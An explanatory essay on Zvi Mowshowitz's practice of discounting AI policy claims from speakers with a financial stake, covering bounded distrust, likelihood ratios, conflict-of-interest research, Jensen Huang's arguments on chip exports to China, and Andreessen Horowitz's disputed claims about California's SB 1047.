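# Zvi Mowshowitz on discounting AI policy claims from people "talking their book"

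## What "talking their book" means and how Mowshowitz uses it

Talking one's book means arguing in public for whatever would benefit one's own holdings or business. The phrase comes from trading, but technology writers now also apply it to arguments about artificial intelligence, where many of the best-informed speakers work for, invest in or sell to the companies that new laws would regulate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, repeatedly advises readers to ask what a speaker on AI policy stands to gain, and to give self-serving claims less weight as evidence. This advice is easy to overuse, since almost everyone who knows much about AI has some stake in it, and even easier to apply only to opponents.

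### From the trading desk to AI policy

A trader's "book" is the set of positions the trader holds. The glossary of GFMI, a financial training company, gives "swap book" and "options book" as typical uses. A bank that owns a lot of some bond does better if clients want that bond, so its sales staff have a reason to praise it, which is called talking their book. *Pundits Talking Their Book* (Bankers Anonymous, 2015) is by a former Wall Street bond salesman who did this for a living. He feels no guilt about it, because his clients were professionals who did the same to him, and both sides got good at recognizing it. He objects to doing it with audiences who don't recognize the practice. His main example is Bill Gross, founder of the bond manager PIMCO, whose newsletters, he says, had for twenty years ended with a case for buying bonds. He suggests checking whether a pundit leaves out the other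 side of the trade, and preferring experts who admit what they cannot predict, which is a decent test until advocates learn to pass it.

Others in finance see nothing wrong with this. The Reformed Broker's *Oh no! They're talking their books!* (2011) responded to complaints about hedge fund managers who had promoted their own positions at a charity conference. The blogger asked what else they should talk about, and said he would rather hear people recommend ideas they have put money into than things they merely want to sell. He has a point, since a manager may study bonds, decide they will rise, and buy them before recommending them. But another manager may believe in bonds because they already own them, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

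Two finance scholars built a model around that confusion. Pasquariello and Wang (2017), in *Speculation with Information Disclosure*, imagine a speculator who privately knows what an asset will prove to be worth, v, and how much of it she already holds, e. She cares partly about her eventual trading profit and partly about the price in the short run, as a fund manager does whose pay depends on the fund's current value. Before trading she may publish a signal:

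s = δe + (1 − δ)v

Here δ is the weight on her holdings, between 0 and 1. The signal reflects only the asset's value when δ = 0 and only her position when δ = 1. Anywhere in between, listeners cannot separate the two, even though they know δ. If δ is one half, a signal of 10 could mean an asset worth 12 and a holding of 8, or an asset worth 6 and a holding of 14. Dealers respond by moving the price some way toward her holdings, as she intended.

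Yet prices in the model still reflect more of her private information than they would if she kept quiet, so book-talk is useful evidence even though it is biased. Pasquariello and Wang also examined mutual fund companies' disclosures through three major newspapers, and found more of them where managers probably had stronger short-term incentives. In one respect, the model makes real speakers look better than they are, because its speculator commits to δ in advance and announces it, while lobbyists do not publish the weight they put on their clients' interests.

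Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, raised the same worry about guests in 2023. At the start of *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he told Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that he had mostly avoided interviewing venture capitalists because they find it hard not to talk their book. Andreessen replied sarcastically that Thompson's other guests were "pure as the driven snow." Thompson partly conceded the point. He said he preferred to hear a founder do it, since a founder is all in and has no choice, and that his policy was fading anyway. Andreessen added that his firm is a registered investment adviser and that he tries not to bring up specific companies. That offers little reassurance about AI policy, because a law on AI developers can change the value of a whole portfolio without anyone naming a company in it.

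In August 2026 Casey Newton applied the phrase to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Newton matched the policy proposals in a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg to Meta's interests. Faster approval of data centers may help Meta's young business of selling computing power. Looser limits on training data would help it against lawsuits from people whose work it used. Legal protection for distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, would let Meta draw on its rivals' work. Newton found all of this unsurprising and called it a tech chief executive's "foremost obligation" in such an essay. His harsher criticism was mainly that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds power and barely discusses whether anyone can control the systems. Newton also discloses at the start of the column that his fiancé works at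 Anthropic, a rival of Meta, so readers who discount Zuckerberg's claims because of his stake have some reason to examine Newton's more closely too.

### Bounded distrust

Mowshowitz is a former trader who now considers himself a journalist. His newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, includes a long weekly roundup of AI news and argument. It is free to read and supported by voluntary subscriptions. He has a side in the debate over AI regulation. He thinks advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and in *AI #64* (May 2024), one of the weekly roundups, he favored light regulation of what people do with present systems, combined with rules on the most advanced models themselves.

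His advice about interested speakers draws on an idea he shares with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. In Astral Codex Ten's *Bounded Distrust* (2022), Alexander imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it broadcast live footage of a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium. The liberal should believe the report because, although Fox slants its coverage, faking a massacre would go far beyond anything it has done before and might destroy the channel. Alexander also describes a Washington Post article that left readers thinking Abraham Lincoln and Karl Marx were friends, though almost every sentence in it was literally true. Its claim that Lincoln regularly read Marx rested on his reading a newspaper that printed Marx. A conservative who notices this can still trust the Post's report that Joe Biden won the 2020 election fairly, because every major institution had examined that claim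 and the experts stated it outright. Listeners can keep using a biased source if they learn which things it distorts and which it doesn't. Alexander concedes that this skill is hard, and that people who lack it may be safer distrusting everything.

Mowshowitz replied the same year in *On Bounded Distrust*. He accepted the core of the idea and argued that Alexander had described the rules of an earlier and more honest decade. By 2022, he thought, the price of breaking them had fallen, and sources could even lose standing with their own side for keeping to them. He also spelled out why the stadium report deserves belief:

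- It makes a clear physical claim with specific details.
- If it is false, everyone will know soon.
- Getting caught would cost the channel a lot relative to what it could gain.
- The story runs against the channel's interest.
- There is live footage.
- The channel does not habitually tell this kind of lie.

He then supposed that there was no footage and that the story came from a channel that would welcome it and that tends to stretch the term "mass shooting." His confidence fell from near certainty to about 95 percent. So a motive to deceive, even combined with a habit of stretching the term, only slightly lowered his confidence in a claim that anyone could soon check. Policy claims usually have less to support them. A company's forecast that a bill will ruin its industry lacks nearly every support on the list, because it describes no physical event, may take years to be proved wrong, does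 the company little harm if it is, and serves the company's interest in the meantime.

A year later Mowshowitz condensed the essay into a practical guide, mostly about reading newspapers. Its central instruction is to work out which rules each class of source can be assumed to follow. In the body of a news article, journalists will avoid falsehoods that someone could physically disprove, but they may omit facts, insinuate, and call anyone an expert. Headlines may contain outright lies. Mowshowitz says readers should assume that politicians lie about everything, all the time. Companies and governments sometimes engage in what he calls bounded lying, where they describe matters as better than they are by a roughly fixed amount, and a reader who knows the amount can subtract it. In Alexander's example, Soviet citizens who heard the harvest announced as "good" rather than "glorious" prepared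 to starve.

The correction fails when the prize is large enough for a source to tell a lie that works only once, because nobody trusts the source in the same way afterwards. Mowshowitz calls this using the "One Time," after the poker player's joke about being owed a single lucky card. A standard discount on corporate statements about AI is therefore most dependable on routine matters and least dependable when a law could reshape an industry, which is when readers most want it. The discount also becomes less accurate once an audience learns to apply it, because speakers then have a reason to exaggerate more. The guide has only about a sentence on companies and offers no method for measuring how far a given company shades the truth. Applying it to AI lobbying means extending a theory that Mowshowitz worked out mainly on journalists and public health officials.

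### Stakes, bias, selection and lies

People who accuse someone of talking their book may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

A speaker's stake depends on their circumstances, such as what they own, who pays them, and what a rule would cost them. A reader can often look this up, but it doesn't establish what the speaker thinks. Bias is the effect of the stake on what the speaker believes. Bankers Anonymous gives an example from the oil slump of 2015, when a friend of the author was hauling sand to drilling sites in South Texas. Everyone whose business depended on the oil price had a theory of why it would soon recover, such as trouble with Iran, a hot summer, or a change of heart in Saudi Arabia. They need not have been lying, since they were frightened and wanted good news.

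A speaker argues selectively by offering only the facts that help their case, whether from calculation or because the others no longer come to mind. Pasquariello and Wang point out that even strict securities rules leave room for selective emphasis that stops short of misrepresentation. Lying means asserting what one believes to be false, so a critic who alleges it needs evidence of what the speaker knew. Showing that a speaker owns shares does not establish that she argued selectively or that she lied.

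Mowshowitz mostly keeps a speaker's motives separate from the merits of the argument, as in an exchange he covered in *AI #64*. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, had written that releasing the most advanced models openly, so that anyone can download and run them, is bad for national security. Josh Wolfe of the investment firm Lux Capital answered that people's positions depend on where they sit on the "cap table," the list of a company's owners. Wolfe wrote that Khosla wanted closed models because of OpenAI, and that he himself wanted open ones because of Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. Mowshowitz found Wolfe's cynicism sad but wrote that it "does not make his actual argument wrong." He then considered that argument, that openness protects against Chinese theft and infiltration, and called it gibberish. He thought better of the response from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist,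 who credited Khosla with genuine concern and suggested that open models might get around Chinese censorship. Mowshowitz disagreed with that too, but thought he could work with it.

In the same passage, he remarked that everyone he had seen claim that everybody is always talking their book favored open models. This is an informal tally by someone on the other side of the debate, so it deserves limited weight, but it does show that he objects to using people's stakes to explain every view they hold, as Wolfe did even with his own views. Mowshowitz uses stakes to decide how far to take someone's word. He put his accusations of lying about SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for developers of the most expensive AI models, under a separate heading, where he noted that not everyone he had quoted was lying or acting in bad faith.

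### Nvidia and the tiger

His clearest remarks on the ethics of the practice come from the same week. Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon had earlier written several pieces about philanthropists who spent money in Washington to promote AI safety. He now reported that technology companies and investors, including IBM, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict safety rules and turn lawmakers' attention to China. Some safety advocates called the report eye-opening. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected that this was normal political participation, and that a company might have decent reasons to resist a rule such as a government-mandated back door in its products.

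Mowshowitz agreed that Nvidia's lobbying was normal. He wrote that Nvidia was trying to get the government to do what Nvidia thought was in its own financial interest, as basically any other major corporation would. He was no angrier at the company than at a child who eats cookies, writing, "The tiger is going tiger." He asked people to admit that Nvidia was a tiger, and that it was bigger than "Fluffy the cat," his stand-in for the much smaller safety lobby. He was complaining about the coverage, which had treated the safety lobby's spending as a conspiracy and Nvidia's as ordinary business.

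Mowshowitz does not keep this even tone throughout. A few paragraphs earlier, he dismisses the industry lobbyists' claim that they are winning over Congress. He says such people lie constantly about such questions, so their statements lack a meaningful likelihood ratio (they would say the same thing whether or not it was true). He offers no specific evidence there that they lie constantly, but his conclusion holds without that accusation. Lobbyists gain by looking like they are winning, so both sincere and dishonest ones would claim to be.

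Mowshowitz applies the heuristic case by case, and this general wording is a reconstruction. Under the heuristic, listeners give a speaker's unsupported word on AI policy less weight if the speaker stands to gain from being believed, and less still if the claim is hard to check. They then judge the argument and the evidence as though a stranger had supplied them.

Interested parties can still be right, and their arguments still need answers. Nvidia, for example, would oppose a rule that hurt its sales whether the rule was good or bad. Rejecting an argument because of the arguer's situation is a fallacy called the circumstantial ad hominem. Khosla's investment in OpenAI has no bearing on whether a foreign government can download a model that an American company has published.

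## How much a speaker's financial stake should change your mind

When Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #64* that tech lobbyists' boasts about winning over Congress lack "meaningful likelihood ratios," he was borrowing from probability theory, which lets a reader put rough numbers on the discount. A likelihood ratio compares how probable a statement is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

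odds after the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 30 percent equals odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, a higher ratio raises it, and a lower one reduces it. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

### A worked example

Suppose a state is considering a law on AI developers, and opponents say it will drive startups out. Before hearing from anyone, a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it will. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration, and each row starts again from 30 percent.

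| What the reader hears | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent with money at stake makes the claim | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 32% |
| A disinterested expert makes it | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 72% |
| A supporter of the law concedes it | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 90% |
| The opponent with money at stake stays silent about it | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 12.5% |

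The expert is less likely than the opponent to warn that startups will leave when the warning is true, but the expert's word is stronger evidence because the expert rarely gives that warning when it is false. The supporter would usually keep quiet even if startups were sure to leave, but would almost never concede the point if it were false, so the supporter's concession should change the reader's mind the most.

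Discounting a claim means changing your mind less because of it. The lobbyist's claim still makes the reader two points more confident that the law is harmful. It would be a mistake to conclude from the claim that the law must be harmless, because that would only follow if opponents were more likely to make the claim when it was false.

The opponent's silence changes the reader's belief much more than the opponent's claim does. With these numbers, the opponent speaks up 88 percent of the time, so the reader learns little from hearing the claim. Silence is rarer and cuts the reader's belief by more than half. The reader can infer this much from silence only if the opponent had a reason and an occasion to speak, and the reader would have heard about it.

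Readers can easily overcount a repeated claim. If ten trade groups make the opponent's claim and the reader multiplies the odds by 1.12 for each, belief climbs to about 57 percent. But if all ten copied one press release, they should count as one source, and belief should stay at 32 percent.

The weakest number in the table is 0.85, the chance that the opponent would raise the alarm even if it were false. If that chance were 0.5, the ratio would be 1.9 and belief would rise to 45 percent. The size of the discount therefore depends mostly on how often this speaker makes such claims when they are untrue. A financial stake is only a clue to that, and a record of past predictions is a better one. Readers can also bias the result, since anyone who dislikes a speaker can pick a number that puts the ratio near 1.

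### Testimony and argument

A critic could object that this is just a quantified version of the circumstantial ad hominem, because it discounts a claim based on who makes it. The usual reply is that testimony and argument call for different treatment. When speakers testify, they ask listeners to take their word for something, so listeners need to judge how reliable they are. But listeners can examine the premises and reasoning of an argument for themselves, as they can with Khosla's point about open models.

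The reply is right, but most policy arguments mix the two. A firm may say that a law would cost it $5 million a year and that firms with thin margins leave when costs rise. Listeners can assess the general point about margins, but they must rely on the firm for the $5 million figure. Selective argument is also a problem, because an advocate with a large budget can probably find one sound argument for almost any position. Hearing one is therefore weak evidence of which side has the better case overall. That is a reason to find the other side's arguments before deciding, but not to reject the ones already heard.

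### What researchers have measured

Medicine offers some of the best measurements of how a financial stake affects evidence, because companies and independent researchers often test the same products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies reported favorable efficacy results 1.27 times as often and reached favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. But the industry-funded studies did no worse on standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment.

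A reader who checked those studies one at a time against the usual criteria would have missed the bias. This is a problem for the advice to judge an interested party's evidence as though a stranger had supplied it.

Drugs might look better in trials funded by their makers because companies fund trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided much of this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding. Across the whole data set, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. Most of the gap arose because trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published.

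The sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other practices in medicine changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline. But registration does let outsiders notice when a trial was started and its results were never reported. Lobbying has no equivalent, so a company that commissions three forecasts of a bill's cost can publish the highest and withhold the others.

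Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that telling listeners about a conflict of interest can backfire. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes an experiment in which 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these groups the estimator was told this in a note under the advice.

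The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Disclosure added $4 to the advice, but the gap between the advice and the estimators' answers grew by only about $2.50, a change that could have been chance. The estimators' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected and felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

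The students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. A second experiment, with 261 participants, used Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advice averaged about $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, respond that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, whereas most real conflicts bias people who mean well. Cain ran the original experiments and so has a reputation at stake, but readers can check this objection against the experiments' designs. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 participants, in which people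 thought worse of an adviser's character after a disclosure even when the advice was good and they had enough information to see that. People may therefore correct too little for biased advice and still judge the adviser too harshly.

### Jensen Huang on selling chips to China

In an April 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips much of the AI industry uses, argued over whether the United States should let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Huang had a large financial stake in the answer. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia* (2026), the company had taken a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter because of restrictions on its H20 chip, and expected to lose another $8 billion in revenue.

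Mowshowitz began *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* by warning that Huang was "doubtless talking his agenda and book." He then applied bounded distrust. From past experience, he expected Huang to make self-serving arguments and frame things aggressively, but not to make provably false statements of fact. He thought a few of Huang's claims came close to being provably false.

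Mowshowitz discounted Huang's word most openly on matters that outsiders could not check. Huang said that Nvidia hands out scarce chips in the order that customers ask for them. Mowshowitz said he had no inside information but did not believe this, partly because he thought the chips would have gone to different customers if it were true. Huang also praised Nvidia's relationship with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. Mowshowitz remarked, "If this wasn't true, he would still say the same thing," which means that the praise is not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). He still accepted that the two companies make the relationship work, because he had other reasons to think so.

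On exports, Mowshowitz mostly argued the merits, and his replies to Huang would be just as strong if Huang owned no Nvidia shares. Huang mainly claimed that China already has the computing power it needs. He said it makes 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips and has so much spare electricity that it can wire together more of its older ones. Mowshowitz granted that the figures were probably right but denied that they supported the conclusion. Patel had cited estimates that China has about a tenth of America's computing power. And if Chinese data centers stand powered but empty, as Huang said, they lack chips. Mowshowitz added that Nvidia already sells every chip it can make, so each one it sends to China is one that a customer elsewhere does not get.

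Huang had a better argument about developers. Programmers who learn to build on Nvidia's chips and its software, CUDA, find it hard to switch, and Huang said that half the world's AI developers are in China. He thought pushing them toward Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, was foolish. Mowshowitz replied that China wants to make its own chips and would block Nvidia's sales if they threatened Huawei. That is a forecast of what a foreign government will do, so it is less certain than his point about limited supply.

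The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, also found Huang incoherent on China's computing power. He asked why customers pay so much for Nvidia's chips if older chips wired together do the job. He also noted Huang's remark that Chinese researchers write clever algorithms "because they're limited in compute." That remark hurts Huang's case, so it deserves more weight than his assurances that China has plenty of compute, although he made it in passing while arguing that algorithms matter more than hardware.

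Smith was somewhat kinder to Huang than Mowshowitz was. He thought Huang had made some important points, though badly, and that the case for export controls was coherent but relied on many assumptions. Smith's verdict isn't fully independent, since he had praised Mowshowitz's analysis and had argued in January that the controls were working. But readers can assess his question about Nvidia's prices without trusting him.

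Expert agreement on export controls may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who generally favors faster development, who said that young researchers in the field are hardly taken seriously unless they support the controls. If that is true, many would support them whether or not they were wise. Mowshowitz answered that a debate can also look one-sided because one side only wants to make money at everyone else's expense. He said he would like to hear good arguments against the controls but had not heard any.

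Mowshowitz did agree with Huang on several smaller points. He thought that American and Chinese researchers should talk about AI safety, and that scaring Americans away from useful AI would be a serious mistake. He also thought Nvidia was right to stay out of the cloud business, unless superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) leaves everyone but the AI labs powerless.

Mowshowitz also disclosed his own stake: "I am a direct shareholder of Nvidia. I am long." He therefore gains if the share price rises, yet he was arguing against sales that Huang badly wanted. Arguing against his apparent interest makes a financial motive for his view less likely. But he does not say how much he owns, and if Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, as he argues, then the controls cost its shareholders little. He had also worried about advanced AI for years, and owning the shares does not offset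 the influence of that worry on his view.

Mowshowitz's argument is weaker when he infers what Huang wants. He concludes that Huang cares only about Nvidia's chip sales. His main evidence is a passage in which Huang called it good news when an AI model runs best on American hardware and bad news when models run best on foreign hardware. Mowshowitz took this to mean that Huang would count even a Chinese lead in AI as a win if it ran on Nvidia chips. But he does not discuss a later </thinking>reply in Patel's transcript, *Jensen Huang*. When Patel asked about Chinese companies using Nvidia hardware to be the first to build an AI that finds the security holes in American software, Huang said, "It's not good. So let's not let it happen." This counts against Mowshowitz's reading, but it is weak evidence about Huang's motives, because an executive who cared only about sales would have said it too.

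Mowshowitz wavers about Huang's sincerity. He calls Huang "legitimately unpilled" on superintelligence, meaning that Huang honestly does not expect it. But when he discusses why it matters who gets the chips, he decides that Huang "understands perfectly well and is pretending not to." The evidence for honest disbelief is stronger. Huang told Patel that he missed an early chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not grasp how much computing power it would need. That is embarrassing for a chip seller to admit, and it fits someone who underrates AI. Mowshowitz offers little evidence of pretense beyond the weakness of Huang's arguments.

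A stake can also produce sincere belief. In the coin experiment, advisers who profited from high guesses privately valued the jars at over a dollar more than the other advisers did, even though they earned a bonus for accurate private estimates. That difference could be due to chance, but it is what Cain and Banker would expect. Huang may well believe his case because he runs Nvidia. That kind of sincerity would not give his claims about exports more weight, since a sincere but biased executive would say the same things whether or not they were true. Sincerity does matter to Mowshowitz's complaint that Huang "keeps trying to mislead us to get permission," because that is an accusation about intent.

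Actions that cost money can reveal more than an interview. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China although the US government had approved the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That same month, Huang resigned over a personal scandal and the board reinstated him 11 days later, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Both parties in Washington were also scrutinizing the company's approach to export controls at the time. Under that much pressure, a company that cared only about profit might have stopped selling too.

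## Andreessen Horowitz's claims about SB 1047

SB 1047 is an easier case than Huang's interview, because much of the argument was about what a public document required. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. The final version of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model at a cost of more than $10 million.

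Developers of these models had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They had to write a safety protocol before training began, publish it with trade secrets removed, and hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026. The attorney general could seek a court order against a violation, but could fine a developer a share of its training costs only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

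Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had a large stake in the bill. In a letter to Wiener on August 2, 2024, a16z (2024) reported more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers. The firm cited these figures to show its "keen insight" into the technology. Few of those companies were likely to spend $100 million training one model. But startups often build on open models, as the firm pointed out, so a rule that discouraged large companies from releasing them could hurt many of its investments.

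The bill changed several times, so a claim could be true in May and false in August. The table compares three versions. The first is the spring text, as Mowshowitz describes it in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation* (May 2024). The second comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 18 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

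| Provision | Spring 2024 | June 18 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 calculations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Same as June |
| Fine-tuned models covered | None | At least 3 × 10^25 calculations | The same, and over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Report to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no perjury clause |
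| Shutdown rule | Copies in a person's "custody, control, or possession" | "A covered model," and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |

### Startups

On June 19 the firm published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), an interview with general partner Anjney Midha. Midha said that cheaper models would soon match the most expensive ones, so the threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models." That was a fair criticism of the spring text, which covered any model with similar performance, but the June text exempted any new model that cost less than $100 million to train, however capable it was. Midha also asked whether the $100 million included salaries and data. The June text counted only computing power, at market prices.

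Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied on July 1 that the bill did not apply to startups. This was nearly right, except that a startup that spent $100 million on one model would have had to comply, and the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost. a16z pointed out the missing minimum in its August letter, and the legislature added one that month.

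The rest of the firm's case on startups was weaker. It said that even early-stage startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was how much startups had raised. It also counted three existing models above "this threshold," citing the rule for fine-tuned models. That count was wrong when the firm made it, because the rule applied only to someone who fine-tuned a covered model, and Wiener had noted that no public model had yet reached 10^26 calculations. The firm was also wrong at the time to say that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill put its duties on whoever did the original training or a very large amount of fine-tuning.

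Midha predicted that most startups would have to leave California. Wiener answered that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. The firm replied with a reasonable legal argument that the bill did not say so and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. Mowshowitz, who went through the final text in August, thought Midha's prediction was nonsense and offered to bet against it. He expected the bill to apply directly to a handful of startups at most.

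### Jail for perjury

Y Combinator, a startup incubator, made the most alarming version of the perjury claim, writing that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse." Andreessen Horowitz's introduction to the interview was more careful. It warned that misrepresenting a model to the new state agency could lead to jail, which was true if the person did it knowingly. But Midha then objected to criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad," which the June text did not impose.

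Wiener called Y Combinator's claim false and Andreessen Horowitz's "misleading." He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not count. Mowshowitz had said the same in May, adding that California prosecuted only a handful of people for perjury in 2022.

In August a16z conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct. It now argued that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of. This is a plausible forecast of how companies would behave. The firm also said an executive might face criminal liability for leaving out a dire but unlikely outcome, which is hard to reconcile with its concession. The legislature removed the perjury clause later that month.

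### Shutdown and open models

In its August letter, a16z said that the shutdown rule applied to all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not." Such a rule would prevent developers from letting the public download their models, because they could not shut down the copies people had downloaded. Wiener had written a month earlier that the rule applied only to models the developer controlled, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear."

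The wording was less clear than Wiener said. In early June, an amendment exempted models released under open licenses, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The text before the committee on June 18 replaced that exemption with a requirement that developers be able to stop "a covered model," without mentioning control. But it also classed an unmodified copy as a "derivative," and the requirement applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled. It therefore probably did not cover a copy that someone else had downloaded, and the Assembly committee read it the same way.

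The final text added the missing words about control. Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who said open models could not comply with that version was either misinformed or lying. That judgment is fair for the final text but too harsh for the August 2 letter, which identified a real gap in the draft.

The firm had a better argument about open models, and the committee's staff supplied evidence for it. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 calculations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. The staff doubted that developers could guarantee safety through that much fine-tuning. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and noted that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, one part in 65 million, could begin to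 change how OpenAI's models behaved.

Mowshowitz answered that the final bill held developers liable only if they had failed to take reasonable care and the model had made a real difference to the harm. He thought a company should not release a model if doing so meant negligently risking a catastrophe. People who think the benefits of open models outweigh that risk will disagree, and reading the bill more closely will not resolve that disagreement. Midha's claim that the bill would leave open-source AI research in the United States "completely crushed" was also a forecast, but it was much more confident than this evidence supports.

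### Vague wording and impossible proof

Midha said that the bill required developers to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" to cause the harms it listed, and asked how anyone could prove a negative. His claim was false when the firm published it. According to the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, the bill's text at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. The claim was closer to the April 16 text of *Senate Bill No. 1047*, which offered an exemption to developers who could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, though the exemption was optional and required less than proof.

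By August, a16z had moved to a different objection. It quoted the line about certainty and complained that the bill did not otherwise explain what "reasonable assurance" meant. It also objected to the broad definition of artificial intelligence. Wiener had replied to similar complaints by inviting both firms to suggest better wording and pointing out that the definition could hardly cover ordinary software, since the law applied only to models above the size and cost thresholds.

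Whether "reasonable assurance" is too vague is a matter of judgment. The legislature replaced it with "reasonable care," the usual standard in negligence cases, which Mowshowitz thought was the best one available. The alternatives he saw were strict liability, a government checklist, or a panel of officials, and he expected companies to like those less. Courts had long experience with reasonable care, but little in applying it to a model that a stranger had altered.

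### Was the campaign dishonest?

Mowshowitz based his charge that the firm lied mostly on comparisons between what opponents said and what was in the bill. The firm's investments explain why it would fight the bill, but they are not evidence that it lied. In *AI #64*, in May, he criticized Martin Casado, another partner at the firm, for a Wall Street Journal article that presented concern about dangerous AI as a plot by large companies against open source. Casado's main evidence was that those companies had agreed to join a government board on protecting critical infrastructure. Mowshowitz called the message "deeply disingenuous" and added Casado to a list of people whose arguments he would no longer routinely answer. In August he accused Andreessen Horowitz and Meta of leading a "deeply dishonest" campaign to spread information that they knew was false.

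The comparison with the text shows that several of the firm's statements were false, but not what the firm knew. Some of the errors fit an earlier draft, so Midha may have been working from an old version, and he did urge listeners to read the bill. But the firm's lawyers had clearly read the line about certainty by August, and the June interview is still on the firm's website without a correction. Lovely also notes that in 2023 the firm told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how AI models reach their answers, had been "resolved," a claim Casado later retracted. The firm did not respond to Lovely's request for comment. All this is good evidence that the firm was careless with facts that hurt its case, and weaker evidence that it set out to deceive.

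### Tracing claims and checking consistency

Readers can also test a campaign without guessing at anyone's motives by tracing a repeated claim back to its source, as Lovely did. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source developers, but she did not disclose that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Several members of Congress also wrote against the bill. Nancy Pelosi then cited Li and those members, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members. The maker of a documentary about the bill described a similar chain that began with Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying. Because some of these opponents were citing others, they should count as fewer independent sources than they appear to be.

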